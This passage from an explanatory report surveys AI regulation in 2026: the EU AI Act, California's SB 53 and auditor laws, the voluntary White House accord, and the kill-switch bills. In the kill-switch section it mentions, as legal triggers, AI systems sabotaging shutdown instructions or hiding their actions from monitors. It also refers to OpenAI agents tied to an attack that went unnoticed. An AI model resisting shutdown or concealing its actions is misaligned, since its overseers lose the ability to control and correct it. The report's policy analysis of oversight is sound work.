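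In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a member of the institute's advisory board, recommends a version for AI. He thinks Amodei's evaluators would do a similar job but not be independent enough. His larger concern is that companies regulate themselves well only when they expect the government to step in if they fail, and he doubts that the American government can still make that threat credible. Trout also lists a constant threat of regulation among the reasons nuclear self-regulation worked.

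AI companies also have less in common than reactor owners did. Two electricity companies in different states seldom competed for customers, so one could show the other its methods with little risk to its business. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see what a competitor most wants to know. Victor proposes hiring independent engineers instead of borrowing them from the companies.

### Laws that bind developers

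Developers already face some binding rules, but the main American measures of autumn 2026 were voluntary commitments or proposals.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law | Companies that supply these models in the EU | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers of the most powerful models | In force since January 2026 |
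| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Organisations that assess or audit AI | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Developers of large commercial systems | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Frontier Act | Proposed | AI developers, with duties that depend on size | Introduced in July 2026 |

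The EU's AI Act has the strongest rules. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when several of the 2026 accidents happened.

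California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as an incident involving at least 50 deaths, more than $1 billion in damage, or chemical or biological weapons. They must also report serious incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that this reporting duty mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not have to be reported. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Illinois (SB 315) and New York have similar laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

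California's two newer laws cover the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess safety risks, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their work, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they provide otherwise. They should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but they do not appear to require developers to hire one. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to recommend by 16 November whether the state should require independent checks of developers' safety plans, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, and wider incident reporting. Five days later he appointed experts to help, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

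The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. It would require audits of developers, and a new official in the Commerce Department could license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The accord lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump described this as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

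The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine. Ross Anderson found a similar arrangement unreliable for security products, because the manufacturers chose and paid the testers.

The accord may still be useful as a private standard. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared practices and accepted that the government might later put the measures into law (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). American cities similarly adopted the insurers' wiring code, but insurers had been enforcing that code with their own money.

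The companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" for their board committees to have met by that January date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Kill switches

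Several politicians want developers to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the House version, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or stop their systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The government would not have a switch of its own. Officials would normally start with milder steps, such as blocking certain users or reducing a system's computing power.

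The Department could act if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The death and damage thresholds are far lower than those in California's definition of a catastrophe, and some triggers require no harm.

Senator John Kennedy's version would leave the decision to the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The House bill largely avoids this problem because it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year.

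A switch works only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it did not connect them with the attack until the attack was over. The House bill might not have applied anyway. It covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn money from it, so it might not cover a model still in testing.
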